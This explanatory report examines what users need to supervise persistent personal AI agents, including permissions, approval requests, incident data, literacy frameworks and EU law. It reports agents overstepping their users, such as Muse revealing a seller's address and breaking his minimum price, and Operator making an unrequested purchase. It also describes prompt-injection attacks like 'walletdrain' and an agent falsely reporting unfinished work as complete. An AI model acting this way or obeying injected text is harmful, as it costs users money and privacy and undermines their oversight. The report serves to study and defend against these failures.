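# Skills users need to supervise a persistent personal AI agent over time

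## Persistent personal agents and what it takes to supervise one

A persistent personal AI agent is a system that keeps its memory and access between sessions and acts on one person's behalf over weeks or months. It reads and answers that person's email, moves appointments, buys things and bargains with strangers, often while the person is asleep or at work. Meta, OpenAI and xAI all released such agents to consumers in the second half of 2026. The person an agent acts for is its user (lawyers and economists say "principal"). The user also has to supervise the agent, which means deciding what to delegate, setting limits, granting access, answering its requests, checking what it did, and stepping in when its behaviour drifts or goes wrong.

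In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and left the selling to Muse, Meta's new agent. Within a day, a buyer was outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, given out his home address for the pickup and, when the buyer arrived, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Robb later learned the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions. He had granted them when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which held his pickup address, and had assumed that the agent would still check with him. On another item, Muse seems to have hinted that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error that Meta acknowledged.

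Robb's two mishaps have different causes. The software handled the address as a setting allowed, but Robb had misjudged that setting. He had given Muse a clear instruction about the price, which it did not follow. Reading the settings more carefully would have protected the address, but it would not have kept Muse to the price unless Robb had also made it show him each message before sending it.

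### What the agent consists of

An agent is built around a large language model of the same kind that runs a chatbot. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, distinguish this model from an "action layer". The model interprets the user's goal and turns it into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan through tools, memory and outside services. The two run in a loop, with the result of each step going back to the model, which then picks the next. An action is any operation the agent carries out with a tool, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file.

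A persistent agent also needs stored credentials so that it can log in without the user. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta describes a dedicated virtual computer in its cloud that holds each user's data and logins, and says that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. A memory lets the agent act on details that the user mentioned only once. MK (2026), in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, describes a file of written instructions at the core of many agents, often with a name like soul.md, which sets out the agent's role and what it should not do without asking.

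The last part is a schedule or trigger, which is anything other than a message from the user that starts the agent working, such as a set time, an incoming email or a message from another agent. This may be the most consequential part for the supervisor, because the agent can start work when nobody is watching. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which covers a business product, lists schedules and triggers among the things that determine what data an agent can reach, along with instructions, files, memory and connected apps.

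### The products of late 2026 and the access they want

Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI followed with "dots", always-on helpers that connect to ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's xAI, had entered beta in August. People who want to run an agent themselves mostly use two open-source projects, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Both run on the user's own hardware or a cheap rented server and connect to messaging apps, calendar, email and files. According to MK, they then work largely alone.

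All of these agents do more for a user who gives them more access. Before the launch, Android Authority took Muse's App Store listing as a sign that it would connect to Gmail, Google Calendar and health apps, and perhaps to bank accounts. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (2026), would love the help but does not trust Muse or dots with email, banking details or health records.

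Access is also hard to revoke fully. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent given access to a credit card account reads the whole transaction history almost at once, and that disconnecting it later does not remove what it has already seen. An agent that reads a user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote to them.

### Permissions, requests and records

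A permission is access or authority that software grants to the agent and can withhold. Muse users can let the agent read their mail without letting it send any, and Axios reports that they can confine a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. A limit is broader and includes anything the user decides in advance that the agent may not do. Robb's minimum price was a limit given as an instruction, so it depended entirely on the model complying.

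An approval request asks the user to allow or refuse an action or a plan before it happens. In Grok Bot, the request is a card in the chat that shows the proposed operation and its inputs. The user can choose "Allow once", "Always allow" or "Deny". "Always allow" can save a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance for a class of actions (allow, ask or never), so approving one message can also approve many later ones. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists an intermediate option that approves the current action and future low-risk ones on the same account.

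An automated reviewer handles many actions without asking the user. The reviewer is a separate model that allows an action, blocks it or passes it on to the user. Meta's reviewer is called Sentinel and xAI's is called Auto Review. In every case, the agent should leave an action log, a record of what it did, with what data and to whom. Meta promises Muse users a complete trail of past and planned actions.

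Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a stranger might include a line in an ordinary email telling the assistant to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The user's requests and the stranger's email both reach the model as text, so the model can confuse them. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* specifies that Auto Review does not count text from an email or web page as the user's request. OpenAI advises users of its ChatGPT agent to enable only the apps a task needs and to avoid prompts like "Check my email and handle everything."

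Reversibility describes whether an action's effects can be undone, by whom and until when. A user can restore a calendar entry at any time and return a purchase while the shop still accepts it, but can't take back an address once a buyer has seen it. Approval comes too late once the agent has acted, and xAI's guidance warns users that approving or denying an action does not reverse completed work.

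### Why a chatbot is easier to supervise

When a chatbot drafts an email, the user reads it and decides whether to send it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, point out that most research on how people work with AI assumes this arrangement, in which the system recommends or generates and the user evaluates each output. An agent removes that evaluation step. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, it bought a dozen for about $31, whereas a system that could only report would have given him a list. The purchase was overreach, an action beyond what the user's task called for.

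Passi and Singh add that the user of an agent delegates decisions about how to pursue a goal as well as the work itself. The agent can misread the goal when it plans or depart from the plan when it acts, which they call the goal-plan-execution gap. Checking the final result will not always expose this gap, because an agent can reach an acceptable result in a way its user would have forbidden. They also expect reliable agents to be harder to oversee in one respect, because people become complacent after long stretches of good work.

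### Supervision as a repeating cycle

There is little research on what people do when they supervise agents, and one of the few detailed studies is about programmers. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used coding agents daily. From the interviews, the researchers identified four forms of oversight work.

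Control in advance happens before the agent has a task. The developer sets how much it may do alone, writes a file of base instructions, or lists things it must never delete. Some interviewees spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings even though they were experienced. In joint planning, the developer and agent draft a plan together and split the job into small pieces, so the agent has less to guess. Live monitoring means watching the agent work and interrupting it when necessary. Later review, which the developers talked about most, means reading, testing and correcting what the agent produced.

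Hardly anyone monitored the agent closely while it ran. Most never looked at its reasoning, and those who did only skimmed it. Participants noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that they monitored so little because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after being interrupted and corrected, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

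Over months of use, these four kinds of work turn into a cycle. One developer described the instruction file as something "you're constantly maintaining, improving, and iterating", and the advance controls developers wrote depended on the failures they had already met or could imagine. What they find in later review therefore shapes the next limits they set. The user of a personal agent will probably watch even less than these developers did, since much of the work starts on a trigger, so more depends on what the user sets beforehand and checks afterwards. Users also have weaker tools for both, because there is no test suite for a message to a keyboard buyer, while developers can run tests and compare the changed lines of a program one by one.

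The sample calls for some caution because 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were skilled users. The technology has also had more than a year to develop since then. Dhanorkar and colleagues say that the division into four partly reflects the interview questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run. The division is still a handy way to break up the work.

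### What the user needs in order to intervene

A user can go through the whole cycle and still supervise badly. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents, set out four conditions for effective oversight:

- Knowledge: the user understands what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail.
- Observation: the user can see and interpret what it does, including the intermediate steps.
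- Control: the user can direct it, for instance by restricting its tools and data or by requiring confirmation.
- Timely intervention: the user can pause, redirect, roll back or shut down the agent before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Robb had some control, since he could later disconnect Muse from most of his apps. But he did not know what "always allow" covered, and he observed nothing until the buyer was at the house, when it was too late to stop anything.

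In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. One reason Passi and Singh give is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. A full record is not enough to provide that account. In a study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to work out which two presidential birthplaces in the United States are farthest apart from west to east.

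Passi and Singh conclude that oversight cannot rest on the user alone, because users would then become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they had no real means to prevent. They want agent builders and the organisations that deploy agents to share the work, with deployers providing time, training and authority. This is persuasive for a laboratory or an office, but a private user has no employer to provide any of that, and the company that built the agent usually runs it too. Better design would considerably reduce the user's share of the work, but someone would still have to know what the user wants done with their inbox.

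### What 695 incidents show

The broadest evidence on how supervision fails comes from a Carnegie Mellon University study by Wang and colleagues. They started with 3,754 records from two public AI incident repositories as of June 2026. They searched these for agents by product name, tag and title, removed duplicates, and checked 950 candidates against the underlying news reports. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent had caused a failure or harm while interacting with people. They used these to develop a list of failure modes, revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds.

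They also coded each incident for autonomy. In the 453 incidents coded as low autonomy, the user took part in each contribution the agent made. In the 242 coded as high autonomy, the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or looked on. Two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents to check consistency, and they agreed almost perfectly on autonomy. One incident can count under several modes.

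| Failure mode | What breaks down | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they face an AI, or in what role it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or who checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent is doing, did or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 45 | 36 |
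| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it has consequences | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | An attempt to stop the agent or take over does not work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Those affected cannot undo or correct the outcome | 22 | 20 |
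| Behavioural drift | Behaviour moves away from the role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Old permissions spread to new activities | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Users lean on the agent for support or judgment | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occur at both levels, but their form changes with autonomy. An undetected failure at low autonomy is typically a document that looks right but isn't. At high autonomy, it can be an error that the agent carries into its next steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's deployment as well as the model. The deployment determines how much the agent completes before the user returns, whether the user returns before the consequential step, and whether the effect is reversible.

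The cases make this plausible but don't quite prove it. The researchers didn't run one model on one task under two configurations, the kind of test they now recommend. Every mode appears at both levels partly because they drew up the categories from a collection in which two thirds of the incidents were low-autonomy. They also define "agent" broadly. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026 and include Alexa speakers, companion chatbots and a Tesla on Autopilot, so much of the record concerns systems quite unlike Muse.

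The figures in the table cannot be turned into failure rates, because neither repository counts the errands that went well. Public repositories also favour severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and they rarely include mistakes that users fixed without reporting or never noticed. The search missed some documented cases too. In a sample of 280 records that it had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which would scale to roughly 230 across all the records left out.

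## How these skills differ from digital literacy and AI literacy

Matt Robb misjudged what "always allow" would let Muse do with his address, even though he reviews consumer technology and presumably knows more about apps and their settings than most people who try Muse. Schools and employers have taught digital literacy for years and now teach AI literacy too, but researchers disagree about how much of that training helps someone supervise an agent. Some think supervising agents requires new skills, while others think good managers already have the skills they need. A third group would rather fix the products than train the users.

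### What the existing frameworks cover

Digital literacy, the older subject, covers finding and judging information online, communicating, making digital content, and protecting one's data and devices. The European Union's reference framework for it is DigComp, the Digital Competence Framework for Citizens. According to the think tank interface, the current version, DigComp 3.0, integrates AI across all its competences.

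Most work on AI literacy builds on the definition in *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020). Long and Magerko were concerned that AI was spreading through consumer technology while the public understood little about it. They defined AI literacy as the ability to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool in daily life and work. "Collaborate" could include working with an agent, but the definition does not address AI that acts for someone while they are away.

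The AILit Framework is an international AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. The European Commission and the OECD launched the final version on 18 June 2026. It has 19 competences in four domains: Engage with AI, Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. Many of the competences involve judging what an AI produces, such as deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an output.

The "Manage AI" domain of the AILit Framework comes closest to supervision. Learners decide whether a task suits AI, break a problem into steps, and assign each step to a person or a system. At the advanced level, they also set checkpoints, monitor progress against criteria, and change the division of work when something goes wrong. In one classroom exercise, they watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when a person should override the software.

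These habits are useful for someone with an agent, but in most of the exercises the learner is present while the AI works and can throw away the text or picture it produces. None of the 19 competences covers prompt injection, giving a system access to an account, revoking that access or undoing an action, and none requires the learner to decide on a standing rule.

### Three assumptions that agents break

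Nama (2026) argues in *Agentic Literacy Debt* that agents require a different kind of literacy because the existing kind rests on three assumptions that no longer hold. The paper dates from May 2026, a month before the final AILit Framework.

AI literacy assumes that the user can evaluate what the AI does. A chatbot's output appears on the screen, but an agent carries out chains of actions that its user mostly doesn't see. AI literacy also assumes that mistakes can be caught in time, since someone who gets bad advice can reconsider before acting on it. An agent can send money or delete a record in milliseconds, before the user can reconsider. Finally, AI literacy assumes that the user stays in control because the AI only informs and the person acts. When an agent acts for the user, the user keeps the authority but can't see how the agent is using it.

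Nama's main example is a prompt injection attack on users of OpenClaw, known as "walletdrain". Attackers placed instructions in public social-media posts, and agents that read the posts made cryptocurrency transactions their users had not authorised. The users had not believed a false answer or misused a tool, so by the usual standards of AI literacy they had done nothing wrong.

The assumptions don't fail as completely as Nama suggests. The paper treats an agent's actions as irreversible, but some can be undone, and an approval request lets the user evaluate others in advance. Unlike a chatbot user, however, an agent's user can't assume they will be able to evaluate, change or discard the result. If the agent only drafts a reply, the user can still do all three. Once the agent has sent the reply, the user can evaluate it in the log but can't take it back. Before delegating a task, the user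 therefore has to work out which of the three will still be possible.

Nama lists six competences that people need when they delegate to agents:

- Delegation: understanding what authority one is granting.
- Oversight: monitoring and constraining the agent's actions.
- Accountability attribution: working out who has to answer for any harm.
- Attack surface awareness: recognising that others can manipulate an agent through the data it processes.
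- Agent-specific informed consent: being able to tell whether one is dealing with an agent or a person.
- Calibrated trust: recognising that too little trust is a failure as well as too much.

Informed consent matters as much to the people an agent deals with as to its user. Robb's buyer may well have believed Robb himself typed "Yep, I'm here!"

The "debt" in Nama's title is the shortfall that builds up when companies release agents without helping the public to understand them. Nama thinks it compounds in three ways. The most relevant to a single user is habit, because each permission granted without looking makes the next one easier to grant, and people rarely revoke old ones. The other two are that agents increasingly interact with other agents, and that organisations that skip this teaching once are less able to provide it later. These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper is conceptual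 and contains no data of its own. Nama presents its evidence from healthcare, fraud and internet access as illustrative.

Nama also claims that no existing framework addresses delegation or oversight, and cites UNESCO's 2024 framework for students and two academic ones. The "Manage AI" domain is a partial exception. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) independently supports a narrower version of the claim, concluding that AI literacy frameworks do not cover the supervisory and accountability skills that professional engineers need. For private users, the clearest gaps are in granting and revoking access, reversing actions and recognising manipulation.

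### The case that these are old management skills

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, is much less worried about a skills shortage. In *Management as AI superpower*, a January 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, he argues that many people already have the skills they need to work with agents or can learn them. He calls these "management 101 skills": explaining what you need, giving effective feedback and finding ways to evaluate the work.

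Mollick taught a class in which students had four days to create a startup with AI tools. Most were in an executive MBA programme and few had ever written code. He estimates that they got about ten times as far as earlier students had in a full semester without AI, and credits their experience of scoping problems and recognising bad work. The class can't really establish that this experience made the difference, since everyone had the new tools and there was no comparison group of non-managers.

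Mollick's account of a good brief is more useful for a personal agent. Film directors, architects and the US Marines all use standard documents to explain what they want, and Mollick finds that these work well as instructions to an AI. They include the goal and the reason for it, the limits of the delegated authority, what "done" looks like and which outputs are needed. They also include what the person wants to see along the way and what the worker should check before reporting back.

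Mollick also offers a rule for deciding whether to delegate a task. It depends on how long the task would take the person (H), how likely the AI is to produce acceptable work (P), and how long it takes to request, wait for and evaluate that work (A). Someone who tries the AI once, and does the task themselves if it fails, spends A + (1 − P)H hours on average, so the expected saving is PH − A.

Mollick's numbers come from GDPval, an OpenAI study that compared AI models with professionals. The tasks took experts seven hours on average, checking the AI's work took about one hour, and the best models of the time tied or beat the experts in 72% of cases. Multiplying 72% by seven hours gives a PH of about five hours. After subtracting the hour of checking and some time for writing the prompt, Mollick gets an average saving of three hours.

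The rule works for drafts because a failed draft wastes only time. When an agent sends messages or spends money, a failure can also do damage, so the user has to subtract the expected damage from the saving. That can make delegating a bad choice even when the agent is very reliable. Letting Muse answer buyers saved Robb a few minutes per message, which isn't worth it if one of the messages gives a stranger his address. The checking time also changes, because a persistent agent keeps producing things to check.

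The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2026 that quite a lot of management experience transfers to "managing" coding agents, such as communicating clearly and setting achievable goals. The consultant Tim Dasey made a similar case to teachers in 2025, listing these "agent management" skills: setting goals and delegating, designing boundaries, monitoring performance, anticipating how an agent might misread an instruction, and using resources sensibly. But Dasey writes that an AI needs tighter bounds and closer monitoring than people do, because most people we work with are trustworthy, while an AI "might go off the rails."

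The best experimental support comes from *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025). Participants led groups of AI agents in solving problems, and separately led several randomly assigned groups of humans. The random assignment let the researchers estimate how much each leader improved a team's performance. Skill at leading AI agents correlated strongly with skill at leading humans. Good leaders of both asked more questions and took more conversational turns. They also scored higher on social intelligence, fluid intelligence and decision-making, but did not differ from other leaders in age or education.

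This is good evidence that leading people and leading AI agents draw on some of the same abilities, but it covers only part of what the user of a personal agent has to do. The agents in the experiment stood in for human teammates on a shared problem, and leading them did not involve deciding who could read an inbox or which permission to revoke. An experienced manager may write an excellent brief without knowing that a line in a stranger's email can redirect the agent.

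### The case that the product is at fault

Users can't exercise a control that the product doesn't have. If an app offers one "Allow" button for the whole inbox, even the most careful user can only accept it or go without. Nama accepts this too, and describes a typical agent as having such a button, with no choice of scope and no visible way to revoke access. The agent keeps logs, but developers designed them for debugging. On this account, the default settings determine how much a user can learn to supervise.

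Muse and Grok Bot, which came out later in 2026, offer finer choices than that, but Robb's accident still happened. Someone who favours the literacy view would say that the setting was there and Robb misunderstood it. A designer could answer that no reasonable person expects "always allow" to cover telling strangers where they live.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) puts much of the responsibility on developers. It defines the boundary as the set of decisions about what people may delegate to a system, under what authority, with what oversight and how control returns to them. The paper argues that developers should specify these decisions openly as requirements, rather than burying them in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies as they do now. It proposes a written policy for each agent that grants authority in tiers. Its two examples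 are an agent that coordinates hospital discharges and one that reviews code, so it is unclear how well the idea would work for a household.

Some failures also have little to do with how the user delegated. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users give agents considerable authority over how to do a task, and examines whether agents use it as users expect. Muse did not handle the minimum price as Robb expected, and software that blocked any lower offer would probably have helped more than a better briefing.

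Better controls still leave work for the user, and adding controls can increase that work. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how hard it is to fit agents to individual preferences without exhausting people with constant reconfiguration. It also warns that people who can't evaluate an agent's abilities and risks can't make informed decisions about delegation, so the benefits could go mostly to people who can. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call for both carefully designed interfaces and training, within policies that set how much autonomy suits each kind of task.

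### What evidence would separate the three views

The views overlap, and nobody above holds that only one thing matters. They do lead to different predictions.

| View | What should predict good supervision | What should improve it most |
|---|---|---|
| New skills | Knowledge specific to agents, even among experienced managers | Teaching about permissions, reversibility and prompt injection |
| Old management skills | Experience of briefing people and checking their work | Practice in delegating |
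| Product design | The interface, with only small differences between people | Better controls and safer defaults |

A single experiment could test all of these. Researchers would recruit experienced managers and people who have never managed anyone, and teach a random half of each group about agents. Everyone would then supervise the same agent in a simulated inbox with a small budget. Half would get coarse controls, and half would get fine-grained ones with safe defaults. The tasks would contain planted problems, such as a request for more access than the job needs, an email with a hidden instruction, and a report that unfinished work is complete. The researchers would count unnecessary permissions, harmful actions the agent carried out, and errors users missed.

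If untaught managers did well on every problem, Mollick would be largely right. If they wrote good briefs but fell for the hidden instruction until someone taught them about it, that would support Nama. If the design view is right, the better interface would help almost everyone and shrink the differences between them. A one-hour session wouldn't show how people's attention changes after three quiet months, so the researchers would also need to retest the same users later.

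None of the works above makes this comparison. The results would probably vary by problem, since a good brief helps with a vague task but does little against an attacker. The experiment would need a sound measure of how well someone supervises an agent, which does not seem to exist yet.

### What existing tests measure

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, September 2026) reviews 24 empirical publications in search of such a measure. Verí started from an earlier systematic review, which had found 16 AI literacy scales by mid-2024, 13 of them self-rating questionnaires. A targeted search then added work up to 17 August 2026. Of the 24 publications, 22 report on a test, questionnaire or other assessment. One of the other two compares teachers' self-ratings with their test scores, and the other reports Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews with 17 developers.

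Verí sorts what these instruments measure into four domains. The domains are separate targets rather than levels of one skill, because someone can know a lot about AI and still rely on it badly.

| Domain | What it covers | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and use | Recognising AI, understanding it, applying it and reasoning about ethics | AICOS-S, a 12-question test with norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults |
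| Epistemic oversight | Checking the sources and evidence behind an AI's claims | The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, whose high scorers also did better at a fact-checking task |
| Reliance calibration | Dividing the thinking sensibly between oneself and the AI | A questionnaire about reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use, filled in after solving a problem |
| Operational control | Managing an agent's scope, permissions, plans, recovery and proof of work | No validated individual test of the full set |

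Existing assessments barely cover the last domain, operational control. Verí groups the 22 assessment reports into 20 instruments and finds nothing on operational control in 17 of them. Another has a single question about customising an agent. The remaining two, a set of teamwork measures from a game and a scenario test from a US Navy robotics course, cover part of the domain. In that course, the scenario test was more informative about applied AI literacy than generic tests were.

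Verí names seven behaviours that no validated test of individuals covers as a set:

- choosing the smallest set of permissions and possible actions that a task needs;
- recognising when new evidence invalidates an approved plan;
- preserving a known-good state, and deciding whether to continue, narrow the task, rewind, restart or escalate;
- separating the roles of maker and reviewer, so that the same reasoning does not anchor both;
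- isolating the work of agents that run in parallel, and planning in advance how to reconcile it;
- distinguishing an agent's claim that it has finished from independent evidence;
- closing the work with failed, skipped and unverified checks visible.

The wording comes from office and software work, but most of it also applies to household use. If a meeting moves after a user has approved a travel plan, the user needs to notice before the agent buys the ticket. When the agent reports that it has cancelled a subscription, the user can check this independently against the company's confirmation or the next bank statement. Isolating parallel work matters less to someone with a single agent.

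These behaviours are easier to test than Nama's competences because an observer can watch someone grant a permission but can't see whether they understand it. But the list omits recognising prompt injection, which Nama includes, and revoking permissions that a task no longer needs. Verí derived the list from a conceptual framework and reports of oversight work such as the developer interviews, and has not shown that the seven behaviours form a single skill.

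The finding that no full test exists applies only to the publications in the review. Verí did not search exhaustively, and no second person checked the ratings of what each instrument covers. Some existing measures capture individual behaviours on the list.

### Whether people can judge their own AI literacy

Verí combined three studies that gave the same people both an objective test of AI literacy and a self-rating questionnaire, which is much simpler to administer. The pooled correlation between the two scores was r = .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156), where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Taken at face value, this means that self-ratings account for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores.

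The three studies had 120, 514 and 2,131 participants and found correlations of .21, .04 and .05, respectively. To combine them, Verí converted each correlation to a scale on which its sampling variance depends only on the number of participants (z = atanh r, with variance 1/(N − 3)). Each study's weight was inversely proportional to the sum of its variance and an allowance for real differences between studies. The main model estimated that allowance at zero, so the largest study received 77.2% of the weight and the combined correlation was close to that study's .05.

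The interval is wide despite the 2,765 participants because Verí used the Hartung-Knapp method, which accounts for how much the studies' results differ and how few studies there are. With three studies, it multiplies the standard error by about 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96. The ordinary method gives a much narrower interval, from .018 to .092, which excludes zero, so the conclusion about whether there is any relation depends on the method.

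The pooled correlation is also uncertain for other reasons. All three studies come from one research programme, tested German-speaking adults and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so they may share its flaws. The largest study reports a p-value of .11 for a correlation of .05 among 2,131 people, but those figures should give a p-value of about .02. The discrepancy is unexplained, though the correlation may be based on fewer people. Without this study, the pooled correlation is .107, and the interval runs from −.747 to .828, which is compatible with anything from a strong negative to a strong positive correlation.

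Adding the study of 288 teachers raises the estimate to .079, and the interval still includes zero. That study did not report a correlation between total scores, so Verí averaged 12 correlations between parts of the questionnaire and the test. Verí also found other candidate studies but did not finish extracting their results.

So there is no good reason to accept a self-rating in place of a test, though these studies don't show that people have no idea how AI-literate they are. The tests measured knowledge of AI rather than skill at supervising an agent, and people may be better or worse at judging that skill.

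### A test in four layers

Verí proposes a workplace assessment that measures the domains separately, in four layers. The first is an objective knowledge test such as AICOS-S. The second combines a questionnaire on critical thinking with a short task in which the person verifies an AI's claims. The third examines how the person relied on AI while solving a realistic problem. In the fourth, the person supervises an agent in a scenario based on their own job. The scenario includes bounded permissions, a plan to review and a faulty assumption to recover from.

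The assessment scenario should change while it runs. Verí suggests altering one premise partway through and watching what the person does about the agent's scope and authority, or offering a known-good checkpoint after a mistake and seeing whether they repair, rewind or restart. Such questions are harder to coach for than vocabulary. The assessor needs to look at the permissions and checks as well as the answer, because an agent can cross a boundary on the way to a correct answer.

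Most tests add up the scores for each part, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. On a test with four equally weighted parts, someone with full marks on three and none on supervising the agent would still score 75%. Verí prefers "non-compensatory" rules as a design option, under which a person has to meet each requirement separately. For example, a high knowledge score would not offset granting the agent write access during a task that only requires reading.

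A user's knowledge does not limit a permission once they have granted it. An agent with write access can delete a folder whether or not its user can explain how a language model works. A private user might ask an agent to summarise the week's email, and the agent might request permission to send messages as well. Agreeing would be a mistake, because the task does not require sending anything, and understanding the technology would not stop the agent from sending messages.

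Under strict rules, someone might fail because of one slip in an unfamiliar interface, and assessors might disagree about what counts as dangerous. Verí suggests reserving automatic failure for breaches of safety or integrity and scoring ordinary errors on a scale. Before anyone uses the assessment for important decisions, researchers would have to justify the thresholds and measure how often it passes or fails the wrong people. Nobody has yet tested the full assessment or shown that it works better than a simple total. Verí would also like to record what people do with a sandboxed agent, then sample their real work 30 and 60 days later to see whether the scores predict it.

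### What Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed a legal duty on AI literacy since February 2025. Nama calls it the world's first binding obligation of this kind and says it requires a sufficient level of literacy among people affected by AI systems. That description was already too broad in May 2026, and the law has since become weaker.

The original text, in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". The duty covered their staff and other people who operate or use the systems on their behalf, but not everyone affected by an AI system.

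The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this wording. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, taking into account their knowledge and experience and the context of use. They need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. The legislators explain that the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller companies in particular.

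Two new paragraphs require the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to adopt recommendations that take European competence frameworks into account. The regulation's introduction mentions DigComp and the AILit Framework as possible guides. The AILit Framework doesn't cover revoking an agent's access, so recommendations that followed it closely would leave this out too.

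Article 4 does not cover private users. The consolidated Act, which Eduverse reproduces in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". Someone in Europe whose agent runs their private inbox is therefore not a deployer. The company that sells the agent is a provider, but its duty concerns its staff and others who operate the system on its behalf. Customers use the agent on their own behalf, so Article 4 does not oblige the company to teach them anything. The Act's definition of AI literacy does mention "affected persons", which may be where the broader reading comes from.

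At work, Article 4 covers an employee whose company gives them an agent. A freelancer who has an agent answer clients is probably a deployer, since the activity is professional. This coverage may have little practical effect, because interface found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires.

Other rules do cover private users. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. It also leaves consumer protection and product safety law in place.

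## Deciding what to delegate and setting limits

Article 4 doesn't require anyone to teach private users, so they mostly have to work out for themselves which tasks to give an agent. They have to consider both how well the agent does a task and what would happen if the task went wrong, because an agent that writes excellent emails can still do harm by sending one.

### Judging the task

To decide whether to delegate a task and what limits to set, the user mostly needs to consider its stakes, reversibility, privacy and visibility. Stakes are the harm an error could do, and reversibility is whether the user can undo that harm. Privacy covers what the agent has to read to do the task and what it could pass on. Visibility is whether anyone else sees the result, which matters because the user can quietly correct an error in a private calendar but not one in an email a client has already read.

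These properties don't always go together. A transfer between the user's own savings accounts has high stakes, but the user can usually reverse it and nobody else sees it. A condolence message costs nothing to send, but a badly judged one can't be taken back.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* lists 11 task characteristics, including versions of the first three properties but not visibility. It treats drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible, and it points out that tasks requiring a lot of background information expose more private data. Two other characteristics affect how long checking takes. Verifiability is how easily someone can confirm that the result is right, and subjectivity is how much success depends on taste. A user can confirm a dinner reservation in seconds, but may need to read a whole speech to know whether it sounds like them.

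It also helps to consider each action within a task separately. When OpenAI built Operator, its early browser agent, it sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the example of buying shoes, where searching and going to the checkout page come before the purchase. A user can split a task the same way, letting the agent search but making the payment themselves.

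Arora and colleagues advise developers against building an agent where a fixed workflow already does the job, where nobody can verify the outcome, or where the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Their advice also applies to households. For example, a standing order can pay the rent on the same day every month without the risk of an agent misreading an email from the landlord.

### A delegate-or-not calculation

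A simple test combines these considerations. Delegating is worthwhile when the time it saves is greater than the briefing time, the checking time and the expected cost of an error added together:

net saving = time saved − briefing − checking − (chance of error × cost of error)

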